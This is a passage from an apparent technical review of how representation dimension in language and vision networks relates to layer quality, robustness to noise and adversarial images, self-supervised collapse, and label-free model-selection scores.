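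where $p_i$ is each eigenvalue's share of the total. Unlike the usual covariance, the matrix behind these eigenvalues keeps the mean. For $\alpha = 2$, the exponential of $S_\alpha$ is the participation ratio. Skean and colleagues mostly used the limit $\alpha \to 1$, which gives the ordinary entropy.

The entropy across the tokens of a single prompt dipped in Pythia's middle layers. In the 410-million-weight version, most of the seven measures had a strong inverse correlation with task scores across layers, so layers with lower entropy tended to score better. Cheng and colleagues found useful features where dimension was high, but they measured dimension across prompts, not across the tokens of one prompt. Both results can hold if every token vector in a prompt carries a shared summary of the text, because the tokens of one prompt then lie close together while the summaries of different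 prompts can still vary in many directions.

This cannot be the full explanation, because the entropy across prompts was also inversely correlated with task scores. That measure averages each prompt's tokens and does not subtract the mean across prompts. A huge first-token vector, which is nearly the same in every prompt, would therefore add a large shared component and lower the entropy without making the prompts any more alike.

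Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed that the first token does cause the dip within a prompt. Let $c$ be the squared length of its vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest direction then holds at least a share

$$p_1 \ge \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

of the total, where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, here measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. When $c = 99$, the share is at least 99% even without any alignment. They also intervened in Llama 3 by removing one component's contribution to the first token in the first layer. The token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits, whereas it normally drops to 0.02.

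They propose that middle layers compress the text into a few directions, which helps classification and retrieval, while later layers spread it out again to predict the next token. In their tests, linear probes did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, and next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer. But the intervention only shows what causes the dip. Testing whether the dip improves the features would require comparing probe accuracy with and without the intervention.

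Other models give reason to doubt that the dip in entropy makes middle layers good. BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's is fairly flat, yet Skean and colleagues found that middle layers outperformed the last layer in both. Among image transformers, AIM, which learns by predicting the next patch of an image, had both a dip and its best accuracy in the middle layers. The other four, which learn in other ways, improved all the way to their last layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that next-item prediction drives the compression. Next-item prediction could also make the last layers too specialised for other tasks, in which case it would cause both the dip and the middle layers' better performance.

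### Choosing a layer by its dimension

If dimension indicates good features, it should help choose a layer when no labels are available. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 25 pretrained text models. Its main results cover 383 combinations of a bidirectional encoder, a dataset and a test setting. The table compares several selection rules with always using the last layer.

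| Basis for choosing the layer | Change in score (percentage points) | Choice is among the three best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension (TwoNN) | −0.90 | 35% |
| Participation ratio | −0.71 | 41% |
| Always the last layer | 0 | 39% |
| Effective rank | +0.45 | 43% |
| Index of several measures | +1.20 | 52% |
| Best layer, found with labels | +3.00 | 100% |

Intrinsic dimension and the participation ratio both did worse than ignoring geometry. Effective rank did better, although it measures linear dimension, like the participation ratio. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues when the mean is zero, so it gives weak directions much more weight. For 1,000 directions whose variances fall off as $1/i$, the participation ratio is 34 and the effective rank is about 790. A few dominant directions can therefore hide differences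 between layers in the participation ratio that still show up in the effective rank.

The best layer also depended on how the researchers read out the text. It was in the first third of the network in 61% of runs when they averaged over tokens, but in the last third in 67% when they used a special summary token, so no single dimension profile can predict both. The test provides little evidence about left-to-right models such as those in Cheng and colleagues' study. Batra and colleagues tried such models only on multiple-choice questions, where even their combined index gained only 0.11 points over the last layer.

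### Text with a known number of free choices

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) controlled the structure of the text in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* by generating 17-word sentences from a fixed template with 12 open positions, each filled from its own list of 50 words. In one dataset they chose all 12 words independently. In the others they tied neighbouring positions in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three free choices. They also shuffled the words of every sentence, which destroys the meaning but keeps the vocabulary.

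They measured intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and linear dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. In Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, linear dimension grew in proportion to layer width, reaching the order of a thousand, while intrinsic dimension stayed on the order of ten. Both rose with the number of free choices, but shuffling raised the linear dimension and sharply lowered the intrinsic one.

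The measures also changed differently during training. Early on, intrinsic dimension reflected the number of free choices in both normal and shuffled text. After about 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, the differences in intrinsic dimension between the shuffled datasets had nearly vanished, while those between the normal datasets persisted. Linear dimension showed no such transition. Intrinsic dimension also fell sharply just before step 1,000 and then redistributed across the layers. Scores on language benchmarks began to rise at about the same time.

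Lee and colleagues conclude that linear dimension reflects the form of the text and intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning. As further support, they compressed each dataset with a standard file-compression program, where a larger compressed file indicates more surface variety. In seven of nine models, compressed file size had a rank correlation of 0.86 or more with linear dimension. It had almost no correlation with intrinsic dimension.

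The lack of correlation between intrinsic dimension and file size is weaker evidence than it seems. More free choices raise both, while shuffling raises file size and lowers intrinsic dimension. These effects cancel when the normal and shuffled datasets are pooled, so intrinsic dimension can still track surface variety among normal sentences, where variety and meaning change together.

The timing of the transition does not single out dimension either. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the huge first-token vectors and the dip in entropy also appear at about step 1,000 in two Pythia models. The jump in benchmark scores could be linked to any of these changes, or to a further change that causes them all.

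### Model size, post-training and truthfulness

The height of the peak has no consistent relation to model size. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak TwoNN estimate of about 19 to 22 in all six models it tested, although their widths ranged from 768 to 2,048 units. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the peak was higher in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model than in the 2.8-billion-parameter one, but it grew less than the width did. The studies may disagree because they measured at different scales. The location of the peak is easier to reproduce. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also found it in the middle layers, using 100-word passages, along with a late peak in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that the steps of a model's reasoning have an intrinsic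 dimension of about 20 to 25 regardless of scale, while their global dimension varies widely.

Post-training, which adapts a pretrained model to a purpose, can raise or lower dimension. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) found that intrinsic dimension tends to rise as a model learns to follow instructions. Skean and colleagues found higher token entropy in a version of Qwen 2.5 with extra training in mathematics and step-by-step reasoning. They also compared Llama 3 with two versions adapted to produce embeddings. The version trained without labels had higher entropy than the original, while the version with an additional supervised phase had lower entropy. Both were more stable than the original under typing errors, so that improvement did not depend on whether entropy rose or fell.

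The study of truthfulness found that, within one model, correct answers had lower local intrinsic dimension than incorrect ones. This is compatible with good models having a high peak in dimension, because the study compared answers from the same model, while Cheng and colleagues compared models on the same text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that in eleven models the information about whether an answer is correct occupies two to eight dimensions of a vector at least 768 units wide. Comparing an answer's vector with the average vectors for correct and incorrect answers was enough to detect errors.

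### Whether high dimension causes good features

The evidence suggests that high dimension in the middle layers accompanies good features but does not by itself produce them. Probes for syntax and meaning stay accurate in later layers where the dimension has fallen, so a layer does not need a high dimension to hold this information. The network may still have to pass through a high-dimensional stage to extract it. No experiment described here rules that out, because the only intervention, on the first token, changed the entropy within a prompt and not the intrinsic dimension across prompts.

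A common cause would explain most of the findings. To predict many kinds of continuation, a model has to work out many properties of a text, such as its topic, grammar and tone. Its representations of different texts then differ in more ways, which raises the estimated dimension, and a probe can read off any of these properties. Shuffled text has few such properties, so its dimension stays low. If this is right, artificially adding dimensions to a layer would not improve its features.

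Comparisons with brain recordings are inconclusive. Cheng and Antonello found that the layers that best predict human brain responses to language tend to have high intrinsic dimension. But in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), which used written captions to predict brain responses to images, the best layers came after the high-dimensional phase. Cheng and colleagues say that a causal claim would require removing layers or constraining their dimension while the model processes language.

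## Robustness to noise, corruption and adversarial inputs

Robustness tests change the images but keep the classes the network was trained on. The change can be random noise in every pixel, a natural corruption such as blur, fog or JPEG compression, or an adversarial change chosen to cause errors in a particular network. A network can be robust to one of these changes and fragile to another.

### Ten dimensions and a thousand

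Low-dimensional representations should protect against random noise because a network can discard noise in directions it does not use. If noise has equal variance in 1,000 directions and a layer passes on only ten of them, the layer removes 99% of the noise variance. An attacker can avoid this protection by putting the whole perturbation into a direction that the network does use.

Random noise and adversarial changes affect a linear readout very differently. Suppose the weights are all the same size and form a vector of length 1, and an image scores 1 above the threshold. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every unit changes the score by about 0.1, however many units there are, because the changes largely cancel. An attacker can make a change of the same length as the noise vector but in the direction opposite to the weights, so that the changes in all the units add up.

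| | 10 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of the noise vector | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Typical change in score from the noise | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change in score from an attack of the same length | 0.32 | 3.2 |

With ten units, neither the noise nor the attack changes the image's label. With 1,000 units, the noise is still harmless, but the attack moves the score three times as far as needed to change the label. The attack is stronger than the noise by a factor of $\sqrt d$ for $d$ units. In *First-Order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2019) proved a similar rule, that the total sensitivity of the loss to the input values grows as the square root of their number for many standard architectures before training. In their experiments, this dependence persisted after training but weakened with stronger regularisation. Their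 rule concerns the number of pixels, not the dimension of a representation.

The example assumes that the extra 990 units add no signal. If every unit carried as much signal as in the small layer, the image would score 10 above the threshold with 1,000 units, and the attack would use up the same 32% of the margin in both layers. Giving 990 of the units zero weight would not help, because the attacker could put the full 3.2 into the other ten. The margin matters more than the number of dimensions, which mainly determines how much a test with random noise underestimates an attack.

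A corruption usually falls between random noise and an adversarial perturbation. Fog, for example, might shift many images in a similar direction. With 1,000 units, a shift of length 3.2 changes the label if its cosine with the weights is below −0.32. The cosine for a random direction is typically about 0.03 in magnitude, so most shifts are harmless, but a badly aligned one affects every image it shifts.

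Trained networks do not always ignore noise. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the study of 52 ImageNet networks, noise in the last hidden layer barely affected a ResNet-18 but caused a DenseNet-121 to lose most of its accuracy.

Adversarial attacks change the image rather than the hidden layer, so a low-dimensional hidden layer does not guarantee robustness. A network could map every cat to one point and every dog to another, giving its last hidden layer almost no dimension, and a tiny change to the pixels could still move an image from one point to the other. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) explains why such changes may be easy to find. Training examples fix the decision boundary only in the region of pixel space that the data occupy. Outside that region the boundary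 is extrapolated, so an attack that leaves the region can cross the boundary without making the image resemble another class.

### Attacks and local intrinsic dimension

An early theorem linked vulnerability to local intrinsic dimension. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, studied a classifier that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour. The attacker picks the image's $k$-th nearest neighbour and moves the image part of the way towards it, until this neighbour becomes the nearest. With enough data, the required share of the distance is at most about

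$$\delta = 1 - (2k)^{-2/D}$$

where $D$ is the local intrinsic dimension. For the 100th neighbour, $\delta$ is 41% for $D = 20$, 10% for $D = 100$ and 1% for $D = 1{,}000$. In high dimensions a point's neighbours are all almost equally far away, so a small step is enough to change their order.

Amsaleg and colleagues tested the prediction on up to a billion Gaussian points and on features that deep networks extracted from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The required change shrank as the local dimension rose, but in the network features it shrank more slowly than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes a very large sample. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) adds that the required change also varies less as the dimension rises.

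The theorem by Amsaleg and colleagues is weaker evidence about neural networks than about nearest-neighbour classifiers. It assumes that the data spread smoothly around the image, whereas a good network leaves gaps between classes that an attacker has to cross. Changing the image's nearest neighbour also doesn't change the label if the new neighbour has the same class. Amsaleg and colleagues only conjectured that the trend holds for deep networks.

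Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used local intrinsic dimensionality to detect adversarial images. They expected an adversarial image to lie just off the surface that normal images occupy and to have neighbours from several classes, which would raise the estimated dimension around it. For each image, they estimated the local dimension at every layer from its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours among 100 normal images. A simple classifier used these estimates to separate adversarial images from normal and noisy ones.

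The detector's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random normal or noisy one. Against the strongest attack tested, which uses optimisation to find a small effective change, the AUC was 98.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.8% for the best earlier detector. Against a simpler one-step attack, it was only 82.4%. When the attacker also tried to lower the estimated dimension while fooling the network, the detector that used all layers still caught every attempt.

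The detector was much less successful against stronger attacks. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, varied the attack's confidence, which sets how strongly the network must prefer the wrong class before the search stops. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of adversarial images at the lowest confidence but only 43% at a medium setting, even though its training had included the same attack at the same confidence. Training it on a mixture of confidence levels still left the detection rate below 45%.

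Attacks that Lu and colleagues built on a different network were also hard to detect. In one such test on MNIST, the detector caught 31% of the adversarial images and the network classified less than 1% correctly, so about two thirds of the attacks succeeded. A high local dimension is therefore a common by-product of some attacks but not a necessary one. These detection results also compare images within one network, so they give no evidence that a network with lower-dimensional representations is harder to attack.

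### Training towards a chosen eigenspectrum

To compare networks directly, researchers have changed how fast the eigenspectrum decays. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, trained networks on MNIST with a penalty that pushes the eigenspectrum towards the $1/n$ decay reported in mouse visual cortex. For each eigenvalue $\lambda_n$ from the tenth onwards, with target value $\gamma_n \propto 1/n$, the penalty is proportional to

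$$\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n} - 1\right)^2 + \max\left(0, \frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n} - 1\right)$$

The penalty is 2 for an eigenvalue at twice its target and 0.25 for one at half its target. The second term adds the extra penalty for slow decay, which can violate the smoothness limit.

The networks were tested against two attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes 40 smaller steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit. In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty greatly raised the linear dimension and made the network significantly more robust to both attacks, without any adversarial images in training.

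In a deeper network with three fully connected hidden layers, penalising departures from a $1/n$ spectrum in the last layer alone did not improve robustness, but penalising them in all three layers did. In a convolutional network, applying the penalty to the last layer was enough. Nassar and colleagues also forced the second hidden layer of the fully connected network to have equal variance in every direction, which gives the highest possible linear dimension. This network was less robust than an ordinary one, and applying the penalty to its last layer did not fix this. So raising the dimension improved robustness in one case and reduced it in another.

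The study also compared its spectral penalty with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which limits sensitivity directly. The gradient penalty protected better against attacks, although its networks did not have a $1/n$ spectrum. Under white noise the difference shrank, and the convolutional networks with the spectral penalty did better. A $1/n$ spectrum is therefore not necessary for robustness, and which method works better depends on the type of perturbation.

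Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, tested whether an exponent of 1 is best. They used similar small networks but a simpler penalty, the absolute difference between the fitted decay exponent $\alpha$ and a target. In fully connected networks on MNIST, exponents of about 2 to 3, which correspond to lower linear dimension, gave the most robustness. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed, staying between 93% and 95% in the network with one hidden layer.

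The attacks on the deeper and convolutional networks were chosen to be strong enough to cut accuracy to about half its normal value. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was most accurate on clean images with an exponent below 1 and most robust with an exponent of about 3. A similar network on MNIST had no clear optimum. So the best dimension for accuracy can differ from the best dimension for robustness within the same architecture and dataset.

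These findings seem to contradict those of Nassar and colleagues, who improved robustness by raising the dimension. The two studies used different penalties and activation functions, and Nassar's penalty leaves the nine largest eigenvalues unconstrained. Either penalty could also change the network's sensitivity in ways that the exponent does not capture. The smoothness limit only rules out decay that is too slow, so it does not resolve the apparent contradiction.

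### Training against attacks

The reverse experiment is to train for robustness and then measure the spectrum. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks with versions trained on adversarial images. In both architectures, the robust version had a higher exponent, and so a lower linear dimension, in every layer. The exponents moved towards the value of about 1 measured in monkey V1 but stayed well below it.

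Networks became more robust as they approached $1/n$, from the low-dimensional side on MNIST and from the high-dimensional side on ImageNet. This would explain why one study associates robustness with higher dimension and the other with lower, although Gerum's results are evidence against treating an exponent of 1 as the optimum.

The spectrum predicted robustness poorly across architectures. Among 40 models, 14 of them trained for robustness, Kong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.36 between the spectrum's exponent and accuracy on adversarial images, and even that depended on the regression method they used to choose each model's most V1-like layer. Adversarial accuracy correlated much more strongly (0.77) with how well a model predicted V1 responses. Robust models also had fewer units tuned to very fine detail. Ignoring fine detail could both make a model more robust and steepen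 its spectrum, so the steeper spectrum need not be the cause of the robustness.

### Low rank can help or hurt

*Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018), by Sanyal and colleagues, proposed low-rank representations as a way to make networks more robust. According to *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), later work found that adversarial training lowers the effective rank of weight matrices, and that penalising high rank makes networks substantially more robust to attacks. In that paper's own experiments, however, networks with higher effective rank in their attention and feedforward layers withstood injected noise better.

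Recent results on adversarial attacks also conflict. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examined CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. It measured the dimension of each model's "perceptual manifolds", not of a hidden layer, and compared it with the dimension of natural images. Models with lower-dimensional manifolds were more accurate under attack, and the pattern held for ImageNet models. The manifolds of even the most robust models had a participation ratio of about 250 and a TwoNN estimate of about 150, compared with about 10 and 24 for natural images.

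*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) instead finds that lower dimension can increase vulnerability. It attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Changing one feature then disturbs others, which an attacker can exploit. The overlap is larger in fewer dimensions. The absolute cosine between two random directions averages 0.26 in 10 dimensions and 0.025 in 1,000. In a vision transformer of width 384 trained on CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay reduced the effective dimension far below the width and had effects similar to those of an explicit bottleneck.

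Both results could hold if networks reduce their dimension in different ways. Discarding features that an attacker could use should make a network safer, while packing them into fewer directions should make it more fragile. A participation ratio cannot distinguish these cases. The choice of layer may matter too. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) reports that, in two ResNets, dimension in the early layers predicts vulnerability to worst-case input changes, whereas most other studies measure later layers.

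### Corrupted images of familiar classes

Among the networks that Chou and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, those with higher within-class dimension tended to transfer better to new classes, but this relation did not extend to corrupted images. They tested the networks on versions of the CIFAR-10 images with noise, fog, pixelation, JPEG compression, or altered brightness or contrast. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on these images, though it sometimes failed. The relation between geometry and accuracy varied with the type of corruption.

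The readout probably explains the difference between the transfer and corruption results. A transfer test trains a new linear probe, which can use any variation that the network has kept. A corruption test keeps the original classes and readout. Directions that the readout ignored during training cannot help it, however much information they carry, and a corruption that shifts images along the directions it uses will cause errors. Test accuracy already reflects how well the network and its readout work together on slightly unfamiliar images.

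Robustness therefore has no single relation to dimension, because the tests depend on different directions. A new probe is trained to use directions that improve accuracy, an adversarial attack uses directions that reduce it, and a corruption shifts the image along directions that are not selected for either effect. Lowering the dimension can remove directions of all three kinds, and the effect on robustness depends on which ones are removed.

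Researchers could test this account by refitting the readout on corrupted images while keeping the rest of the network frozen. If the account is right, networks with higher within-class dimension should recover more of their lost accuracy. If they did not, the benefit of high dimension would be specific to new classes and would not depend on the choice of readout.

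## Experiments that raise or lower the dimension directly

Comparing trained networks cannot show whether dimension affects generalisation, because the networks also differ in size, data and training. Deliberately changing the dimension gives better evidence if little else changes. The interventions described so far do not meet that condition. Adding noise to a classifier's last hidden layer raised the participation ratio but also hid information from the readout. A penalty that pushed the eigenspectrum towards $1/n$ may have changed the network's sensitivity in other ways, and the recurrent network with a bottleneck had an extra trained layer. Most other interventions come from self-supervised learning, where loss of dimension is a known failure.

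### Dimensional collapse

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels. In one common approach, researchers make two distorted versions (views) of each image, for example by cropping it at random and changing its colours, and train the network to give similar outputs for both. A network can do this perfectly by giving the same output for every image, but that output is useless, and this failure is called complete collapse.

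The network has two parts. An encoder produces the representation, which researchers keep for other tasks, and a small projector turns that representation into an embedding. Researchers apply the loss to the embedding and discard the projector after training.

Contrastive methods avoid complete collapse by pushing the embeddings of different images apart, but they can still suffer dimensional collapse, a milder failure in which the embeddings don't use all their available dimensions. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained a network on ImageNet with SimCLR, a contrastive method. The embeddings had 128 units, but some of their covariance eigenvalues fell to zero, so they occupied fewer than 128 dimensions.

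Jing and colleagues derived two causes in linear networks. One is strong distortion of the images. In a network with a single weight matrix $W$, training changes the weights at the rate

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W\,(\Sigma_{\text{images}} - \Sigma_{\text{views}})$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{images}}$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between images and $\Sigma_{\text{views}}$ is one of the differences between two views of the same image. If both matrices stay fixed, the weights along an eigenvector of their difference with eigenvalue $x$ change in proportion to $e^{xt}$. Where the views differ more than the images do, $x$ is negative and the weights decay to zero. For $x = -0.5$, less than 1% of the starting weight remains at $t = 10$.

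The other cause appears even with mild distortion, but only in networks with at least two layers. Training aligns the two weight matrices, and each singular value $\sigma_1$ of one matrix then grows together with a partner $\sigma_2$ in the other:

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = x\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = x\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2$$

Large singular values therefore grow much faster than small ones. For example, if $x = 1$ in two directions, and both singular values start at 0.2 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, the smaller pair has reached only 0.115 by the time the larger pair reaches 1. If the inputs have equal variance in both directions, the ratio of the embedding's variances in the two directions grows from 16 to about 5,800. Weight decay has a similar effect in deep classifiers, but this model has no weight decay.

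The projector protects the representation from collapse. Jing and colleagues found that the representation collapsed when they trained SimCLR without a projector. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was 66.5% with a two-layer projector, 61.1% with a linear one and 51.5% with none. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes collapse after the projector but not before it.

A low-rank projector can also have this effect. A fixed one reached 62.3%, slightly more than the trained linear projector. Jing and colleagues also removed the projector and applied the loss to only some of the representation's units, which gave 62.7% and prevented collapse in the representation. Restricting the dimension where the loss is applied can therefore preserve the dimension of the representation. These experiments do not isolate the effect of dimension, because a projector also changes which differences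 between views the encoder has to discard. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear projector works.

### VICReg and Barlow Twins

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, prevent both kinds of collapse with separate terms in the loss. For two batches $Z$ and $Z'$, which contain the embeddings of the two views of $n$ images, the loss is

$$\ell = \lambda\, s(Z,Z') + \mu\,[v(Z)+v(Z')] + \nu\,[c(Z)+c(Z')]$$

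with

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|z_i - z'_i\|^2, \quad v = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}\max\left(0,\,1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\right), \quad c = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of units in the embedding, $z^j$ contains the values of unit $j$ across the batch, $C$ is the covariance matrix of the batch, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Bardes and colleagues used $\lambda = \mu = 25$ and $\nu = 1$.

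The invariance term $s$ pulls the two views together. The variance term $v$ penalises any unit whose standard deviation falls below 1, which rules out complete collapse. The variance term does not prevent dimensional collapse, because all units could carry the same signal. The covariance term $c$ penalises that redundancy.

When every unit has a variance of 1, the covariance term fixes the participation ratio. The eigenvalues then sum to $d$ and their squares sum to $d + dc$, so

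$$PR = \frac{d^2}{d + dc} = \frac{d}{1+c}$$

Lowering $c$ therefore raises the participation ratio of the embedding directly, up to a limit set by the batch size. The default batch had 2,048 images, so the participation ratio within a batch cannot exceed 2,047. Because the embeddings had 8,192 units, $c$ cannot fall below about 3 at unit variance.

VICReg took the idea of decorrelating the units from *Barlow Twins* (2021). That method uses the matrix $C$ of correlations between the units of one view's embedding and those of the other's, and its loss, as *BarlowRL* (2023) gives it, is

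$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum makes each unit agree across the two views, and the second makes different units uncorrelated. Correlations do not depend on scale, so Barlow Twins needs no separate variance term.

Bardes and colleagues added the variance and covariance terms one at a time to VICReg and to BYOL and SimSiam, two methods that avoid collapse in other ways. Both train one branch of the network to predict the output of the other and block the gradient through the branch that supplies the target. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet after 100 epochs.

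| Method | Neither term | Variance term | Variance and covariance terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | Collapse | 57.5% | 68.6% |
| SimSiam | 67.9% | 68.1% | 67.6% |
| BYOL | 69.3% | 70.2% | 69.5% |

In VICReg, adding the covariance term raised accuracy by 11 points with the rest of the loss unchanged, which is strong evidence that redundant embeddings do harm. The same term slightly lowered accuracy in the other two methods, so it seems to help only when nothing else prevents collapse. The term also acts on the embedding, while the probe uses the representation, so the accuracy gain does not measure the effect of the representation's dimension.

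### RankMe and α-ReQ

If collapse is the main danger, a measure of dimension might show which trained model is best without any labels. *RankMe* (2022) introduced one such measure, the effective rank that Batra and colleagues used to choose layers in language models. It computed this rank on the embeddings and concluded that it predicts how well the representation does on other datasets. *α-ReQ* (2022) fitted the decay exponent $\alpha$ of the eigenspectrum and argued that representations are best when $\alpha$ is close to 1.

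Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) tested these scores on 260 vision models, most of them trained with labels, in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*. They computed every score on the representation, since published models rarely include the projector, and compared each with the accuracy of a linear classifier on six datasets. α-ReQ had no significant relation to accuracy on most of the datasets. Among models with $\alpha$ below 1, accuracy on three datasets fell as $\alpha$ rose towards 1, the opposite of the prediction. The fitted exponent also depends on which part of the eigenspectrum is used for the fit.

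RankMe's rank correlation with accuracy was weak to moderate across all models (0.09 to 0.46) but much stronger within most architectures. The table gives the correlations on CIFAR-100.

| Architecture | RankMe | RankMe divided by layer width | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.82 | 0.27 | −0.81 |
| RegNet | 0.90 | −0.54 | −0.56 |
| ResNet | 0.84 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Vision transformer | 0.60 | 0.11 | −0.56 |

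Wider models tend to be more accurate and can also reach a higher RankMe. Dividing RankMe by the width removes or reverses its correlation with accuracy, so much of RankMe's success within a family may come from width. But the division may overcorrect, because RankMe grows more slowly than the width when the eigenspectrum decays.

TwoNN was the most consistent score. Across all models, its correlation with accuracy was negative on every dataset, ranging from −0.76 on flowers to −0.18 on scenes. The correlation remained significant on five of the six datasets after Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters. But it was weakest on scenes and satellite images, and it was not significant for ResNets on four datasets. RankMe and TwoNN correlated with accuracy in opposite directions, which fits the idea that good representations are compact locally and spread out globally.

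### IdEst

Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, propose a score for self-supervised models that uses a different estimator of intrinsic dimension. It starts from the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight links that connects all the points. In $d$ dimensions, the typical distance between neighbours among $n$ points shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, and the tree has $n-1$ links, so its total length grows like

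$$L(n) \propto n^{(d-1)/d}$$

IdEst computes the tree for random subsets of increasing size and fits a line to $\log L$ against $\log n$, where $L$ is the tree's length and $n$ is the number of points. If the slope is $m$, the dimension is $1/(1-m)$. Doubling the number of points leaves the length unchanged on a line, but multiplies it by 1.41 on a surface and by 1.87 in ten dimensions. In high dimensions, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the slope, so a slope of 0.95 gives a dimension of 20 and a slope of 0.96 gives 25.

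Mordacq and colleagues reject TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator because both assume that points scatter independently with locally constant density, whereas self-supervised losses make points depend on one another. They tested the estimators on up to 200 points spaced equally along a helix, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1. The spanning-tree estimate converged to 1, the Levina–Bickel estimate did not, and the TwoNN estimate diverged. TwoNN diverges because every point except the two at the ends has two equally distant nearest neighbours, so the log ratio of those distances is zero. With 200 points, the TwoNN formula gives a dimension of about 144.

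The helix probably exaggerates the problem. A frozen encoder maps independently chosen new images to independent points, whatever loss it was trained with. The convergence theorem for spanning trees also assumes independent points. Mordacq and colleagues compared IdEst with RankMe and two measures of how evenly points cover a sphere, but not with TwoNN, so it is unclear how much IdEst adds.

IdEst was tested on 33 pretrained models, including some trained on image-caption pairs. On ImageNet, IdEst had a rank correlation of −0.74 with linear probe accuracy, compared with 0.49 for RankMe. IdEst computed on ImageNet also correlated strongly with accuracy on other datasets. Models trained on image-caption pairs deviated most from the trend.

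Mordacq and colleagues then trained models with many different settings and used each score to select one. With IdEst, they selected the model with the lowest dimension. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of the selected models. LiDAR is a rank-based score that needs the distorted views from training. DINO trains a network to match a slowly changing copy of itself, and I-JEPA trains one to predict the representations of hidden parts of an image.

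| Training method | Worst and best model | α-ReQ | RankMe | LiDAR | IdEst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 37.5%, 69.1% | 53.5% | 69.1% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| DINO, small transformer | 48.4%, 69.1% | 58.6% | 63.6% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 57.9%, 68.4% | 63.0% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 67.6% |
| I-JEPA, transformer | 49.0%, 66.5% | 49.0% | 61.9% | 63.4% | 66.4% |

RankMe selected the best VICReg model, probably because VICReg's loss spreads variance over many directions, which is what RankMe measures. IdEst selected better models than RankMe for the other methods, and its choices were within a few points of the best model each time.

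Choosing the model with the lowest dimension works only among models that have avoided collapse, because a collapsed network has the lowest dimension. IdEst is also less informative in the first ten epochs of training, when the representations are still highly constrained. Later in DINO's training, IdEst fell while RankMe and accuracy rose. These trends do not show that a change in dimension improved accuracy, because training changes all three quantities.

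### Rising rank and less readable features

Label-free scores can also improve while a representation gets worse. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, generated synthetic images from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy, so that linear readouts could measure how well an encoder represented each factor. The loss, a version of LeJEPA, pulls two views together and pushes the projector's output towards a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, which maximises the output's linear dimension.

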